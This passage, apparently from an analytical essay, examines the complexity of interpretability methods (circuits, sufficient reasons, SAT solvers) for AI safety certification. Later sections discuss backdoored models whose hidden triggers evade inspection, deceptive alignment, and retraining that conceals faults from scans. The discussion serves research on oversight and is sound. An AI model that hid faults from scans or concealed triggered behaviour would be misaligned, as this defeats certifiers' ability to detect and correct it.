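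A one-input circuit is easier to check than a sufficient reason because it only has to reproduce an output that the assessor has already seen, while a sufficient reason has to hold for every completion. An assessor who wants a circuit to support a claim about all inputs faces the Σ₂ᵖ-complete version of the problem.

### Easy questions and greedy searches

Adolfi and colleagues proved that a fast method can always find a quasi-minimal circuit for a given input. In this method, the binary search mentioned in the first section, we put the neurons in some order and imagine removing them one at a time. We start with the whole network, which reproduces the output, and end with an empty network, which we can assume does not. At some point, removing one more neuron breaks the behaviour. Testing the halfway point shows which half contains such a break, and about 20 such tests locate one among a million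 neurons. The result is a sufficient circuit and one neuron in it whose removal breaks the behaviour. Removing unpromising neurons first tends to give a smaller circuit, but this is not guaranteed.

Finding neurons that respond to a concept is easier still. The researcher lists some inputs that contain the concept and some that do not, runs the model on all of them, and keeps the neurons whose activation reaches a threshold on every input in the first list and on none in the second. The work grows only with the number of inputs times the number of neurons. These neurons may have no effect on the model's behaviour, but Adolfi and colleagues note that the search would stay fast if the researcher also required an effect. With or without this requirement, the finding covers only the listed inputs.

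They leave open whether a fast method exists for finding a subset-minimal circuit of any size, a problem that falls between these easy cases and the hard ones.

Researchers find interesting circuits in practice, often with greedy methods. A 2023 algorithm by Conmy and colleagues goes through a network's components one at a time and removes those with little effect on its behaviour. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the NP-hard problems in the table. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that it seems to work because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which share some useful properties with minimal ones. A quasi-minimal circuit reproduces the behaviour on the tested inputs and contains at least one neuron whose removal breaks it, so researchers could mistake it for a full explanation.

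Such a circuit may still contain many unnecessary parts. In the six-node network from the first section, a greedy search removes only v₆ and then stops, although v₁ alone would be enough. The circuit may also be unfaithful outside the test set, since the fast method covers only listed inputs, and no comparable method is known for all inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this explains three complaints about circuit discovery: circuits that fail on new inputs, circuits with unnecessary parts, and results that vary widely between tasks and settings.

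Computational hardness could explain the complaints, but that does not prove it caused them. If P and NP differ, any fast algorithm must fail on some networks, but the theorem does not identify which. A loose tolerance or a poorly chosen patching value could produce the same problems in a network whose smallest circuit is easy to find.

### Settling for an approximate answer

A certifier does not need the smallest explanation, so a method that always came close would be good enough. Size still matters because, with binary features, each extra feature in a sufficient reason halves the number of inputs it covers. With 100 features, a reason that uses 10 covers 2⁹⁰ inputs, while one that uses 60 covers 2⁴⁰.

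Wäldchen and colleagues rule out almost every useful approximation guarantee for probable reasons. Returning all d features trivially gives a set at most d times larger than necessary. They prove that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a factor of d^(1−α) for any positive α. With α = 0.01 and 1,000 features, that factor is about 933, hardly better than the trivial 1,000. The proof takes a formula and makes the output also equal 1 whenever every variable in a long extra block equals 1. If some assignment makes the formula true, a small set of features is enough. If none does, the set has to include nearly the whole block. Even a very crude approximation could tell these cases apart and so reveal whether the formula can be true.

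The theorems on circuits exclude less. Adolfi and colleagues rule out two kinds of guarantee in their 2024 paper, assuming that P and NP differ:

- No fast method always comes within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest sufficient circuit. If one came within d neurons, a researcher could join d + 1 copies of a hard network together and apply it to the whole. With at most d surplus neurons in total, at least one copy would have none, and that copy would be solved exactly.
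- No family of fast methods comes within any percentage the researcher cares to choose, such as 10%, 1% or 0.1%.

The theorems on circuits leave open whether a fast method can always find a circuit within a fixed factor of the smallest size, such as at most twice as large. Such a method exists for the host who wants to prevent quarrels by leaving out as few guests as possible. The host picks any two remaining guests who would quarrel, leaves out both, and repeats until no such pair remains. At least one of each pair had to be left out anyway, so the host leaves out at most twice as many guests as necessary.

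Under further widely held assumptions, Adolfi and colleagues also rule out randomized methods that are fast and right with high probability on every network, and those that are always right and usually fast. They also rule out fast methods that fail in only a small number of cases. But this last result counts failures across all possible networks, and the networks that developers train are a tiny part of that total. It therefore doesn't rule out a fast method that fails on a great many possible networks, and such a method could still work on all the ones that matter.

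Barceló and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can estimate the number of bad completions for a multilayer perceptron to within a chosen percentage of the true count. Such an estimate would have to be 0 when the true count is 0 and positive when it is 1, so it would detect a single bad completion among 2¹⁰⁰. Random sampling can estimate the share of bad completions to within, say, one percentage point, but it would almost certainly miss a single bad one.

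### From perceptrons to transformers

Frontier language models are transformers, which combine attention heads with multilayer perceptrons. Adolfi and colleagues argue that their results therefore bear on any attempt to find circuits of individual neurons in a transformer.

The argument holds for the hardness results if the transformers in question include ones whose attention heads contribute nothing and whose perceptron blocks do all the computation. A method that handled every transformer would then handle the hard perceptrons too. Details such as the activation function differ between architectures, so a full proof would have to rebuild the constructions from a transformer's own parts. The easy results carry over more simply, since finding quasi-minimal circuits or concept neurons only requires running the model and switching parts of it off.

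Many researchers look for circuits made of units larger than single neurons, such as attention heads or whole perceptron blocks. Adolfi and colleagues accept that this simplifies the search but prefer single neurons, which they think better reflect what a network computes. Their theorems do not directly cover searches over larger units. A model with 20 blocks has about a million possible circuits at that level, and a researcher could test them all on a given input. A model with 100 attention heads has about 10³⁰, too many to test one by one. Neither kind of circuit explains what happens inside each unit.

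## Choosing between one input and all inputs

Most of the hardness results above concern finding a small explanation. To see which of them affect a safety case, we can write down the question that would settle each of the five claims about the password agent. The difficulties below are for multilayer perceptrons.

| Claim | Question that settles it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One-decision | Is the recipient alone a sufficient reason for this refusal? | coNP-complete |
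| Region | Does any permitted rewording of a test request change the refusal? | coNP-complete |
| Distribution | On what share of requests does the agent leak a password? | #P-complete to count exactly, much easier to estimate |
| Universal | Is the output "no leak" on one request, with the empty set as a sufficient reason for it? | coNP-complete |
| Goal | None, until someone defines a hidden aim in terms of inputs or internals | Undefined |

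None of these questions asks for the smallest of anything.

### Whether the explanation has to be small

A sufficient reason that includes an unnecessary feature is still true, but it applies to fewer inputs than it could. If the recipient and the time of day together guarantee a refusal, they still guarantee it when the recipient alone would be enough.

A certifier needs more than a true statement, because the whole input is always a sufficient reason (when inputs have a fixed length) and the whole network is always a sufficient circuit. The statement also has to cover enough inputs, and the safety case already determines how many are enough. If the safety case claims that the agent refuses every request with a given recipient, the certifier only has to check whether the recipient alone guarantees refusal, and can skip the search for the smallest sufficient set of input features.

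Small explanations are also easier for people to read, and a small circuit takes less work to analyse in the next step of an argument. For both purposes, an explanation 20% larger than necessary would usually be small enough.

Minimality matters more when a certifier wants to show that a feature played no part. If a sufficient reason for a refusal includes the sender's nationality, that does not settle whether nationality played a part, because the reason may be sufficient without it. Bassan and colleagues call a feature locally redundant if it belongs to no subset-minimal reason for the output. For multilayer perceptrons, deciding this is complete for Π₂ᵖ, the complement of Σ₂ᵖ, whose questions have the form "for every choice, is there a response such that some condition holds?" Deciding the much stronger claim that nationality never affects any output is only coNP-complete. The certifier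 may therefore do better to try to prove the stronger claim, if it is true.

For claims that don't need a smallest explanation, several hardness results drop out:

- the Σ₂ᵖ-completeness of finding a small sufficient reason
- the theorems against approximating the smallest size
- the NP-completeness of finding a small circuit for one input

Checking remains coNP-complete because a safety claim must hold for every completion or every input, and that requirement is the source of the hardness. The one-at-a-time search still reaches a subset-minimal reason with only one check per feature, and a neural network verifier can attempt each check. Bassan and colleagues say that finding the smallest reason for one output would take exponentially many checks.

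### One set of features for every input

For multilayer perceptrons, finding the smallest global sufficient reason is easier than finding the smallest local one, even though a global reason has to suffice at every input instead of just one. The global problem is coNP-complete and the local one is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

Bassan and colleagues reach this result through contrastive reasons. A contrastive reason at an input is a set of features that can flip the output if we change them and leave the rest alone. A global sufficient reason must share at least one feature with every contrastive reason at every input. If it missed one, we could hold the sufficient set fixed, change the contrastive features, and flip the output. The smallest global sufficient reason is therefore the smallest set that shares a feature with every contrastive reason. Dually, the smallest global contrastive reason shares a feature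 with every local sufficient reason.

In the running example f = (x₁ AND x₂) OR x₃, changing any single feature flips the output at some input. The contrastive reasons therefore include {x₁}, {x₂} and {x₃}, and only the full set of features intersects all three.

The second step proves that the subset-minimal global reason is unique. Suppose changing several features flips the output. If we change them one at a time, the output flips at some step, so the feature we changed at that step can flip it by itself at some input. A set is therefore a global sufficient reason exactly when it contains every such feature. The only subset-minimal reason is the set containing only these features, and the one-at-a-time search finds it whatever order it checks features in.

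(Bassan and colleagues illustrate hitting sets with the contrastive reasons {1,2}, {2,3,4} and {4,5,6}, which {2,4} hits. No model could have exactly these contrastive reasons, because {1,4} hits them too and the smallest global reason would no longer be unique.)

A single input can have a very large number of local reasons. If a model takes a majority vote among 101 features and all of them are 1, any 51 features guarantee the output, so there are about 2 × 10²⁹ smallest reasons. A less regular model could have a similar number of candidates of which only a few work, and there is no known shortcut for finding them in general.

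Uniqueness also explains why the global result involves coNP. To refute the claim that k features are enough, someone can list k + 1 features, each with an input at which changing that feature alone flips the output. Anyone can check the list by running the model. To find the set, a verifier has to determine, for each feature, whether changing it alone can ever flip the output.

Bassan and colleagues compare three types of model. Their decision diagrams generalise decision trees. In each cell below, the first entry is for one input and the second is for all inputs.

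| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | P / P | P / coNP-complete | coNP-complete / coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | NP-complete / P | P / coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete / coNP-complete |
| What share of completions keep the output? | P / P | #P-complete / #P-complete | #P-complete / #P-complete |
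| Is this feature redundant? | coNP-complete / P | coNP-complete / coNP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete / coNP-complete |
| Is this feature in every sufficient reason? | P / P | P / P | P / coNP-complete |

Linear models show that global questions are not always easier. The earlier linear model outputs 1 when 5x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ is at least 4. In this model, x₃ matters if some values of x₁ and x₂ bring the sum to just below 4, so that x₃ decides the output. Setting x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 gives 3, so x₃ does matter. With hundreds of large weights, finding such values becomes the subset-sum problem, a standard hard problem about which numbers in a list add up to a target.

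A certifier may learn very little from the global reason, because it leaves out a feature only if that feature never affects any output. In a language model, every position in the prompt can probably affect the output for some text, so the unique smallest explanation would be the entire prompt.

### Why circuits go the other way

Adolfi and colleagues show that finding small sufficient circuits is easier locally, for one input, than for all inputs. The local problem is NP-complete, and the problem for all inputs is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The order is reversed for sufficient reasons, partly because a local sufficient reason must already hold for all completions of the input. A local circuit has no such "for all" condition until it is extended to all inputs.

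Circuits also lack the uniqueness that makes global reasons easier. In the six-node XOR network from the first section, the subset-minimal circuits {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} share no nodes. Since v₃ duplicates v₂ and v₅ duplicates v₄, there are five subset-minimal circuits. Considering all inputs instead of one therefore still leaves many circuits to choose from.

| Explanation | One input: choice of set | One input: "for all" | All inputs: choice of set | All inputs: "for all" |
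|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small sufficient reason | Yes | Yes | No, the minimal set is unique | Yes |
| Small sufficient circuit | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Here, a problem that requires both choosing a circuit and checking it on all inputs is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. A problem that requires only the choice is NP-complete, and one that requires only the check is coNP-complete. If a safety case needs a circuit that is faithful on all inputs but can be any size, the choice no longer matters and only the coNP-complete check remains.

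### Explaining a dataset

The strict global reason has to include a feature even if it matters on only one input in a billion. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, allow exceptions. They draw an input x from a distribution, draw a second input z from those that agree with x on the features in S, and measure how often the model gives both the same output:

v(S) = E_x [ Pr_z ( f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S ) ]

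Here E_x is the average over x. The set S is a global δ-sufficient reason if v(S) is at least δ.

For example, let f = x₁ OR x₂, with all four inputs equally likely. If S is empty, x and z are independent draws. Three of the four inputs give the output 1, so the probability that the two outputs match is v = (3/4)² + (1/4)² = 5/8. If S contains only x₁, the outputs always match when x₁ = 1 and match half the time when x₁ = 0, so v rises to 3/4. If S contains both features, v is 1.

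The authors prove that v never falls when S gains a feature, whatever the distribution. This property is called monotonicity, and explanations of single outputs lack it. At the input (0,1), where f outputs 1, a random completion gives the same output with probability 3/4 if we hold nothing fixed, but only 1/2 if we hold x₁ at 0. Averaged over all inputs, such losses never exceed the gains. Take a group of inputs that agree on S, and split it by a feature whose value is 0 or 1. The probability that two outputs match rises by

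2 P₁P₀ (g₁ − g₀)²

where P₁ and P₀ are the shares of the group in which the feature is 1 and 0, and g₁ and g₀ are the shares of each part that give the output 1. A square cannot be negative. In the example, the formula gives 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × (1 − 1/2)² = 1/8, which is the rise from 5/8 to 3/4.

Monotonicity guarantees that the one-at-a-time search ends at a subset-minimal explanation. The search is also fast if the distribution is a dataset. With 10,000 inputs, we run the model 10,000 times and store the outputs. To compute v(S), we go through the roughly 50 million pairs and compare the outputs of those that agree on S. This works for any model we can run, including a transformer. When δ is below 1, though, the minimal set is no longer unique, so the order of removal can again affect the result.

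Finding a set close to the smallest requires another property, supermodularity: a feature adds at least as much to a set as to any of its subsets. In the example, x₂ adds 1/8 to the empty set and 1/4 to {x₁}. Bassan and colleagues prove that if the features are independent, v is supermodular and a greedy search comes within a constant factor of the smallest set for a fixed dataset. For contrastive explanations, the factor grows at most logarithmically with the dataset's size.

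Taken literally, the assumptions behind this second guarantee make it useful in few cases. If the features of a dataset are independent, the dataset must contain every combination of the values that occur. With 20 features that each take at least two values, that means over a million inputs, and we could then try all 2²⁰ sets of features. This objection does not apply to the subset-minimal result, which does not need independence.

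For a single output, the same paper rules out any bounded approximation unless P = NP, even if the dataset contains only one input. (For sufficient reasons, "bounded" must mean within a factor that does not grow with the number of features n, since the whole input is never more than n times larger than the smallest reason.) The proof turns a logical formula into a network that outputs 1 if the formula is true or if every feature is 1. The output to explain is the one on the all-ones input, and the dataset contains only the all-zeros input. A set S is then sufficient if the network outputs 1 when the features in S are 1 and the rest are 0. Some set smaller than the whole input is sufficient exactly when the formula can be true, so even finding a subset-minimal reason would reveal whether it can.

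The results for one output and for a whole dataset are not fully comparable because they test the network on different inputs. The hardness construction runs the network on mixtures of the explained input and the dataset's input, and there are 2ⁿ such mixtures. The fast global method compares only complete inputs from the dataset. If the local question were also limited to those inputs, the one-at-a-time search would answer it quickly for δ = 1, the case used in the hardness proof. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from mixed inputs that are not in the dataset.

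### Inputs outside the dataset

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different 1,000-token prompts, so a dataset of a billion different prompts contains only one in 10⁴⁹⁹¹ of them. The fast method never runs the model on the rest, so two models that agree on the dataset receive the same certificate, even if one of them leaks a password whenever a prompt contains a phrase that the dataset lacks.

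The certificate can mislead even about which features the model uses. Suppose each request in the dataset carries a different reference number, which the model ignores. If S contains only the reference number, no two requests agree on S, so v(S) = 1. The method could then return the reference number as a perfect explanation of the model's behaviour. Long prompts create the same problem, because a few dozen tokens are often enough to tell every prompt in a dataset apart.

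A global sufficient reason can also obscure rare failures. If the agent leaks a password on one request in 1,000 in the dataset, two randomly chosen requests have the same leak status with probability 0.999² + 0.001², or about 99.8%, so the empty set is a global 0.99-sufficient reason. An assessor who took this to mean that the agent behaves the same way whatever the request would overlook leaks that are in the data. To assess safety, the assessor should count the leaks directly.

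Such a certificate can at most contribute to a distribution claim, and only alongside a statistical argument that the dataset represents future requests. It cannot support a universal claim or a region claim about an attacker's options.

Experiments on simplified models show that explanations do fail in this way. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on controlled tasks, including code completion and Dyck languages (strings of correctly balanced brackets). They then simplified the models' internal representations by clustering them or reducing their number of dimensions. The simplified models matched the originals better on data like the training data than on tests of systematic generalisation, where a model must apply what it learned to unfamiliar cases.

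The simplified version sometimes failed where the original model generalised correctly, and sometimes generalised better than the original. The second error is more dangerous for a certifier, because the simplified version they examine would lack a fault that the real model has.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) offers a possible mechanism. To simplify a network's activations, researchers often keep only the top principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. In one small perceptron that had learned an easy feature and a hard one, two components were enough to identify the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance with fewer than four. A simplified picture can therefore omit a feature that matters to a model's behaviour because the feature accounts for too little of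 the variation in the activations.

Adolfi and colleagues argue that the complexity gap between local and global circuits partly explains these illusions. The gap explains why they are hard to rule out, since checking a circuit on every input is coNP-complete. But illusions could arise even with unlimited computing power, because a method applied only to a dataset doesn't determine the model's behaviour on other inputs. The experiments used small models and tasks built to expose the failure, so they show that illusions occur, but not how often they would occur in a frontier model.

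## Asking whether the worst case applies

If P and NP differ, every fast method for checking a circuit or a sufficient reason on all inputs fails on some network, but a certifier's methods may still work on the one trained network under assessment. The theorems also describe how running time grows with network size, not what it is at any particular size. A method that takes 1.001ⁿ steps on a network of size n is exponential, yet it takes only about 22,000 steps when n = 10,000, compared with more than 10⁴³ when n = 100,000.

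The hard networks in the proofs are also unusual because they are logical formulas rewritten as neurons, with weights that a mathematician chose. The proofs do not establish whether training ever produces networks like these.

### Why SAT solvers succeed

The best-known problem that is hard in theory and often easy in practice is satisfiability (SAT), which is NP-complete. Given a logical formula, usually a list of clauses that must all hold, the task is to decide whether some setting of the variables makes it true. To look for bugs in a design, engineers write a formula that can be made true exactly when some input makes the design misbehave, then run a SAT solver on it. *Substructure in SAT* (Williams, 2013) gives the example of a formula with 1 million variables and 5 million clauses. According to Buss, in *(Un)Reasonable (In)Effectiveness*, solvers handle instances with hundreds of thousands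 or millions of variables almost routinely.

A safety question has the same form as a bug search. Both turn "there is an x such that bad(x)" into a formula, and the answer "no" certifies that the problem is absent. Adolfi and colleagues point out that the search for a small circuit that works on one input translates into SAT, while the search for one that works on all inputs does not, because it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. That matters less for a certifier who will accept a circuit of any size, because a solver can then look for a single input on which the circuit and the model disagree. The length of the formula is a bigger obstacle. Even at one clause per weight, a model with a billion weights would give a formula 200 times as long as Williams's example.

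Whether the success would carry over depends on why solvers succeed, and researchers don't really know. Ganesh and Vardi (2020) titled a book chapter *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of SAT Solvers*. After a workshop for SAT theorists and engineers, Vardi concluded that worst-case analysis "sheds very little light" on how the algorithms behave. Solvers also often abandon a search and restart it. This clearly helps in practice, but theorists have not explained whether restarts are essential to the solvers' power, as Li, Fleming and colleagues (2020) note in *Towards a Complexity-theoretic Understanding of Restarts in SAT solvers*.

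*An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (Hemaspaandra and Williams, 2012) discusses one partial explanation, that many practical formulas have a small set of key variables. Once a solver has assigned values to those, a fast method settles the rest. With 20 key variables there are about a million cases to try, however many other variables the formula has. In random formulas, the key set grows in proportion to the number of variables. If a random formula has 10,000 variables and a tenth of them are key, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cases.

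Hemaspaandra and Williams suggest that practical formulas have small key sets because people design complex systems in structured ways, from repeated and largely separate parts. A reader commenting on the blog post *Rethinking Heuristica* (2024) adds that people who encode a problem for a solver avoid patterns that would slow it down. Neither explanation applies to a trained network, because nobody designed its weights. Training might produce helpful structure for some other reason, but solvers' record with chips is not evidence that it does.

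That record may also look better than it is. Another comment on the same post claims that solvers often fail in practice and that people rarely publish the failures. This is only a comment, though it describes a plausible bias.

The solver failures that theorists have proved are worse for certifiers than for bug hunters, because a certifier needs a "no" from the solver, while a bug hunter can stop at the first "yes". When a standard solver answers "no", its run amounts to a proof in a simple logical system called resolution. Some formulas have only exponentially long resolution proofs, including most random ones and the "pigeonhole" formulas, which assert that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no sharing. Standard solvers therefore need exponential time to answer "no" on these formulas, even if P = NP.

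### Whether an understandable explanation exists

A trained network might have structure that makes it easier to explain, because it generalises. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that a network can answer correctly on new data only to the extent that it has picked up regularities in the world. Its internal computations then contain an implicit explanation, which researchers can try to extract.

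Extraction is useful only if people can understand the result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "explanatory optimism" for the conjecture that they can. The strong form says that humans, given enough time and good tools, can understand everything important for the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems. The weak form says they can understand most of it. The conjecture would fail if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which affect the computation but are beyond any human's grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if at least the weak form is true. They offer no arguments that it is, and leave a precise statement and a proof to others.

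Even if the strong form were true, it would establish only that an explanation exists. A network may have a clear explanation that is infeasible to find, just as a guest list may have a peaceful seating plan that nobody can find in a reasonable time.

Regular structure does not make a problem easy either. Hemaspaandra and Williams consider formulas so repetitive that a tiny program can print them. A reasonably fast method for solving all such formulas would prove that EXP = NEXP. These are the exponential-time versions of P and NP, and most researchers believe they are different. Pigeonhole formulas, for example, are extremely repetitive, yet standard solvers fail on them without special techniques. So even if trained networks must be compressible because they generalise, it does not follow that explaining them is fast.

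The weak form is also a problem for safety cases because an explanation of most of a model's important behaviour might leave out the rare behaviour that worries the certifier. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves say that guarantees about a model may need more precise explanations than monitoring or steering it does.

### How often a fast method can be right

Adolfi and colleagues think trained networks are about as hard to explain as the theorems suggest. They write that experiments indicate worst-case analysis captures "a lower bound on real-world complexity". They accept that some trained networks could have structure that makes circuits easy to find, but say the evidence so far is against this.

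The evidence that trained networks are hard to explain consists largely of the unfaithful and oversized circuits described earlier, but a poor search method could produce such circuits even on an easy problem. For example, a greedy search stops too early on the six-node XOR network from the first section, even though that network has only 64 possible circuits and a program can find the best one immediately by trying them all. To show that trained networks are hard to explain, researchers would have to show that better methods also fail on them.

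Adolfi and colleagues also cite Hemaspaandra and Williams for the claim that people underestimate the limits on heuristics, meaning fast methods that are allowed to make some mistakes. The limits are real. They depend on how many instances of length n the method gets wrong, where the length is the number of bits needed to write the instance down:

| Errors among instances of length n | What follows if a fast method does this well on any NP-hard problem |
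|---|---|
| At most some fixed power of n | P = NP |
| At most quasi-polynomial, such as n^(log n) | EXP = NEXP, and every NP problem has a nearly fast method |
| At most 2^(n^ε) for every positive ε, once n is large | The polynomial hierarchy collapses to a low level |

Theorists believe none of these consequences is true, and therefore that no such method exists. The same limits apply to coNP questions, because reversing the answers of a method for coNP questions would give a method for NP questions. They also apply to a method that sometimes returns "don't know", if we count those answers as errors.

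These results assume that:

- the method is deterministic and finishes in polynomial time on every instance
- every possible instance of a given length counts equally, whether or not anyone would ever meet it
- the method must keep its errors low at every length, so a result about growth says nothing definite about one particular length

The second assumption weakens the result most for a certifier. For some NP-complete problems, a fast method can be right on all but about 10³⁰ of the roughly 10³⁰¹⁰ instances with 10,000 bits. Hemaspaandra and Williams explain how to create such a problem from any hard problem by requiring each instance to end in a very long run of 1s. Almost every string lacks the run, so answering "no" is almost always right, and the only hard instances are among the few strings that have it. Drawing strings at random would in practice never find one of these exceptions.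 But if the instances people care about are the ones with the run of 1s, the method is useless even though it is right on almost every string.

SAT solvers show the opposite pattern. Hemaspaandra and Williams note that standard solvers would fail on a very large number of formulas if they had to stop after polynomial time. Engineers have still used these solvers to help validate parts of Intel's Core i7 processor. The number of possible instances an algorithm solves, whether high or low, therefore doesn't predict how well it will do on the instances people have.

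### Networks under pressure to look safe

Chip designers want their designs to pass verification and can change one that is too hard to verify. Ordinary training, by contrast, rewards a network for its outputs, so it neither favours nor penalises structure that a solver or researcher could use.

Training can also hide faults from the person inspecting the network. When developers retrain a model between scans, as Amodei proposes, a clean second scan could mean that the training removed the fault, or that it left the fault in place and changed the internal activity so that the scan no longer detects it.

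In the earlier example of 1,000 models, the scan flagged 180 faulty ones and missed 20. Suppose developers retrain the 180 until they pass, which removes the fault in half and conceals it in the other half. Now all 1,000 models pass the scan, but 110 of them (11%) are faulty, compared with 2.4% of those that passed the first scan. The catch rate measured before retraining no longer applies, because retraining has selected for faults that the scan misses.

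The extreme case is a model with hidden behaviour that no efficient inspection can detect, even with full access to the weights. Cryptographic theory shows that such models can exist under standard assumptions.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, therefore study an easier task. Their defender has a full description of the model and also sees one particular input, and only has to say whether that input triggers hidden behaviour. They define the task as a game:

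1. An attacker chooses a source of inputs and an original function f that answers 0 or 1.
2. A random draw from that source picks one input, the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function that gives the opposite answer to f on the trigger and differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

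The defender needs the trigger to be drawn at random. If the attacker could pick it, either function could be the original and the other the altered version, and the defender would have no basis for telling them apart.

A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time exactly when ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class of functions that the attacker may use. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers, so it measures how flexible the class is.

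Rarer hidden behaviour is easier to catch because of the defender's strategy. The defender runs the function it received on random inputs and uses the outputs to learn a new function. If ε is one in a million, 200,000 random inputs have at most a one-in-five chance of including any altered one, so the new function usually behaves like the original. The defender repeats this many times, takes a majority vote of the learned functions on the suspicious input, and raises an alarm if the result differs from the output of the function it received. This works only if 200,000 examples are plenty for learning a function from the class, which depends on d.

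With realistic computing power, the results are mixed. Christiano and colleagues prove that any class of functions that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. But under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for all logical circuits of polynomial size. A perceptron can reproduce any such circuit using a few neurons per operation, so no efficient defence works for all perceptrons either.

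Decision trees are a more encouraging case, and the defence there resembles interpretability. When inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to count the questions on the path an input takes through the tree. Suppose the original tree has 1,000 possible endpoints and the altered tree differs from it on at most one input in 2⁶⁰. Any input that follows the trigger's path in both trees also gets different answers from them, so at most one input in 2⁶⁰ can follow both paths. The two paths must therefore contain at least 60 questions in total, so one has at least 30. In the original tree, a random input follows a path that long less than once in a million times. A long path is therefore strong evidence that the tree has been altered and that this input is the trigger.

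Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function reached its answer, without running the function on other inputs. They have few other examples. An obvious extension to logical formulas would look for parts that receive an unusual combination of values. This fails on a formula that Thomas Read found. The formula has one hidden exception, but on random inputs every part receives every combination at least an eighth of the time. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form makes the rare event visible. An interpretability researcher who examined a network's components one at a time could be misled in the same way.

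Christiano and colleagues study the game because of deceptive alignment, where the trigger would be an input that lacks the usual signs of training. They say the analogy is flawed because the attacker in the game has to handle a random trigger, while a deceptive model, whose behaviour arises from its architecture and training data, has no such restriction. The relearning defence also looks less promising here, because a similar learning process produced the deception. They expect mechanistic defences to transfer better, if researchers can find them.

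They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of function their impossibility proof uses, but find it much more plausible that a trained model could be obfuscated in a looser sense. Unlike the defender in the game, developers have access to the whole training process, including the data, and that could be enough to find a trigger hidden in the finished weights. A certifier should therefore ask for the training records as well as the model.

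The results also favour monitoring a model in use over certifying it before release. A monitor sees each input as it arrives, like the defender in the game. A certifier has to approve the model in advance, with no suspicious input to examine, and the cryptographic result applies to this harder task.

### Measuring trained networks

An average-case theory would weight instances by how likely they are instead of counting them all. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2006) defines a heuristic's error relative to a stated distribution of inputs. For explanation problems, each input would be a network, and the distribution would be whatever a given training procedure produces from random initial weights and data. A theorem might then establish that some fast method succeeds on 99.9% of such networks at every size, or that none does.

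Somebody would first have to describe that distribution mathematically. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that training is a complex system, sensitive to its initial weights and data. They add that it is unclear whether computational complexity is the right tool for studying how networks learn. A theory of finished networks would have to describe the structure that training reliably produces, but not every step of training.

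Experiments could give an answer sooner. Researchers would train networks of increasing size on the same task, put the same safety question to an exact solver each time, and plot how long it takes. The table shows how far apart two imaginary solvers would be after both take 10 seconds on the smallest network:

| Neurons | Time grows with the cube of the size | Time doubles with every 100 neurons |
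|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 2,000 | 80 seconds | 2.8 hours |
| 4,000 | 11 minutes | 340 years |

Two or three doublings would be enough to distinguish these curves, although projecting either one to the size of a frontier model would still be risky. The researchers would have to report every run that timed out and keep "yes" and "no" answers separate, since a certifier depends on the "no" answers. Running the solver on networks of the same size built from hard formulas would show whether training makes any difference. They could also count the key variables in the trained networks' formulas, which would test directly whether those networks share the property that seems to make chip designs easy.

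They would need a separate curve for networks that developers had retrained until a detector stopped reporting problems. Those networks come from a different distribution, and a solver that works well on ordinary networks might fail on these.

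## Looking for a small parameter

A hard problem can still be manageable if the time needed to solve it grows explosively only with a quantity, called a parameter, that stays small in practice. Adolfi and colleagues recommend looking for such a parameter when a question about circuits proves intractable. Experiments can suggest which quantities are small in real networks, and theorists can then work out which of them make the problem manageable.

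A small parameter doesn't help if the running time still grows as a larger quantity raised to the power of that parameter. Suppose an assessor wants to know whether any set of five features, out of 10,000 binary ones, would flip an output if changed together. There are about 8 × 10¹⁷ such sets, and trying them all at a thousand runs a second would take 26 million years. Doubling the number of features would multiply that time by 32.

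Suppose the question is whether removing any combination of 20 suspect neurons would change the output. There are 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, and testing them all takes 17 minutes. Doubling the size of the rest of the network makes each run slower but doesn't add combinations. The suspect set has to stay small, though, because 60 suspects have about 10¹⁸ combinations, which would take 37 million years to test.

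Trying every set of features is still practical when the sets are tiny. This search for a smallest change works on any model that runs quickly (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025, *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*). With 10,000 features, testing every change of one or two features takes 14 hours, and testing every change of three takes five years.

### Why shallow networks are no easier

Adolfi and colleagues prove hardness for combinations of parameters. Even when all the quantities marked "small" in a row of the table are small at once, theorists expect no fixed-parameter method for that row's question. "Size" is the number of neurons or features the question allows, and "bias" is the constant a neuron adds to its weighted sum.

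| Question, for one input | Depth | Inputs | Outputs | Largest weight | Largest bias | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | small | small | small | small | small | small |
| Ablated circuit | small | small | small | small | small | small |
| Clamped circuit (neurons held at a chosen value) | small | – | small | small | small | small |
| Patched circuit | small | – | small | small | small | small |
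| Necessary circuit | small | small | small | small | – | small |
| Circuit robustness | small | small | small | small | small | small |
| Sufficient reason | small | – | small | small | small | small |

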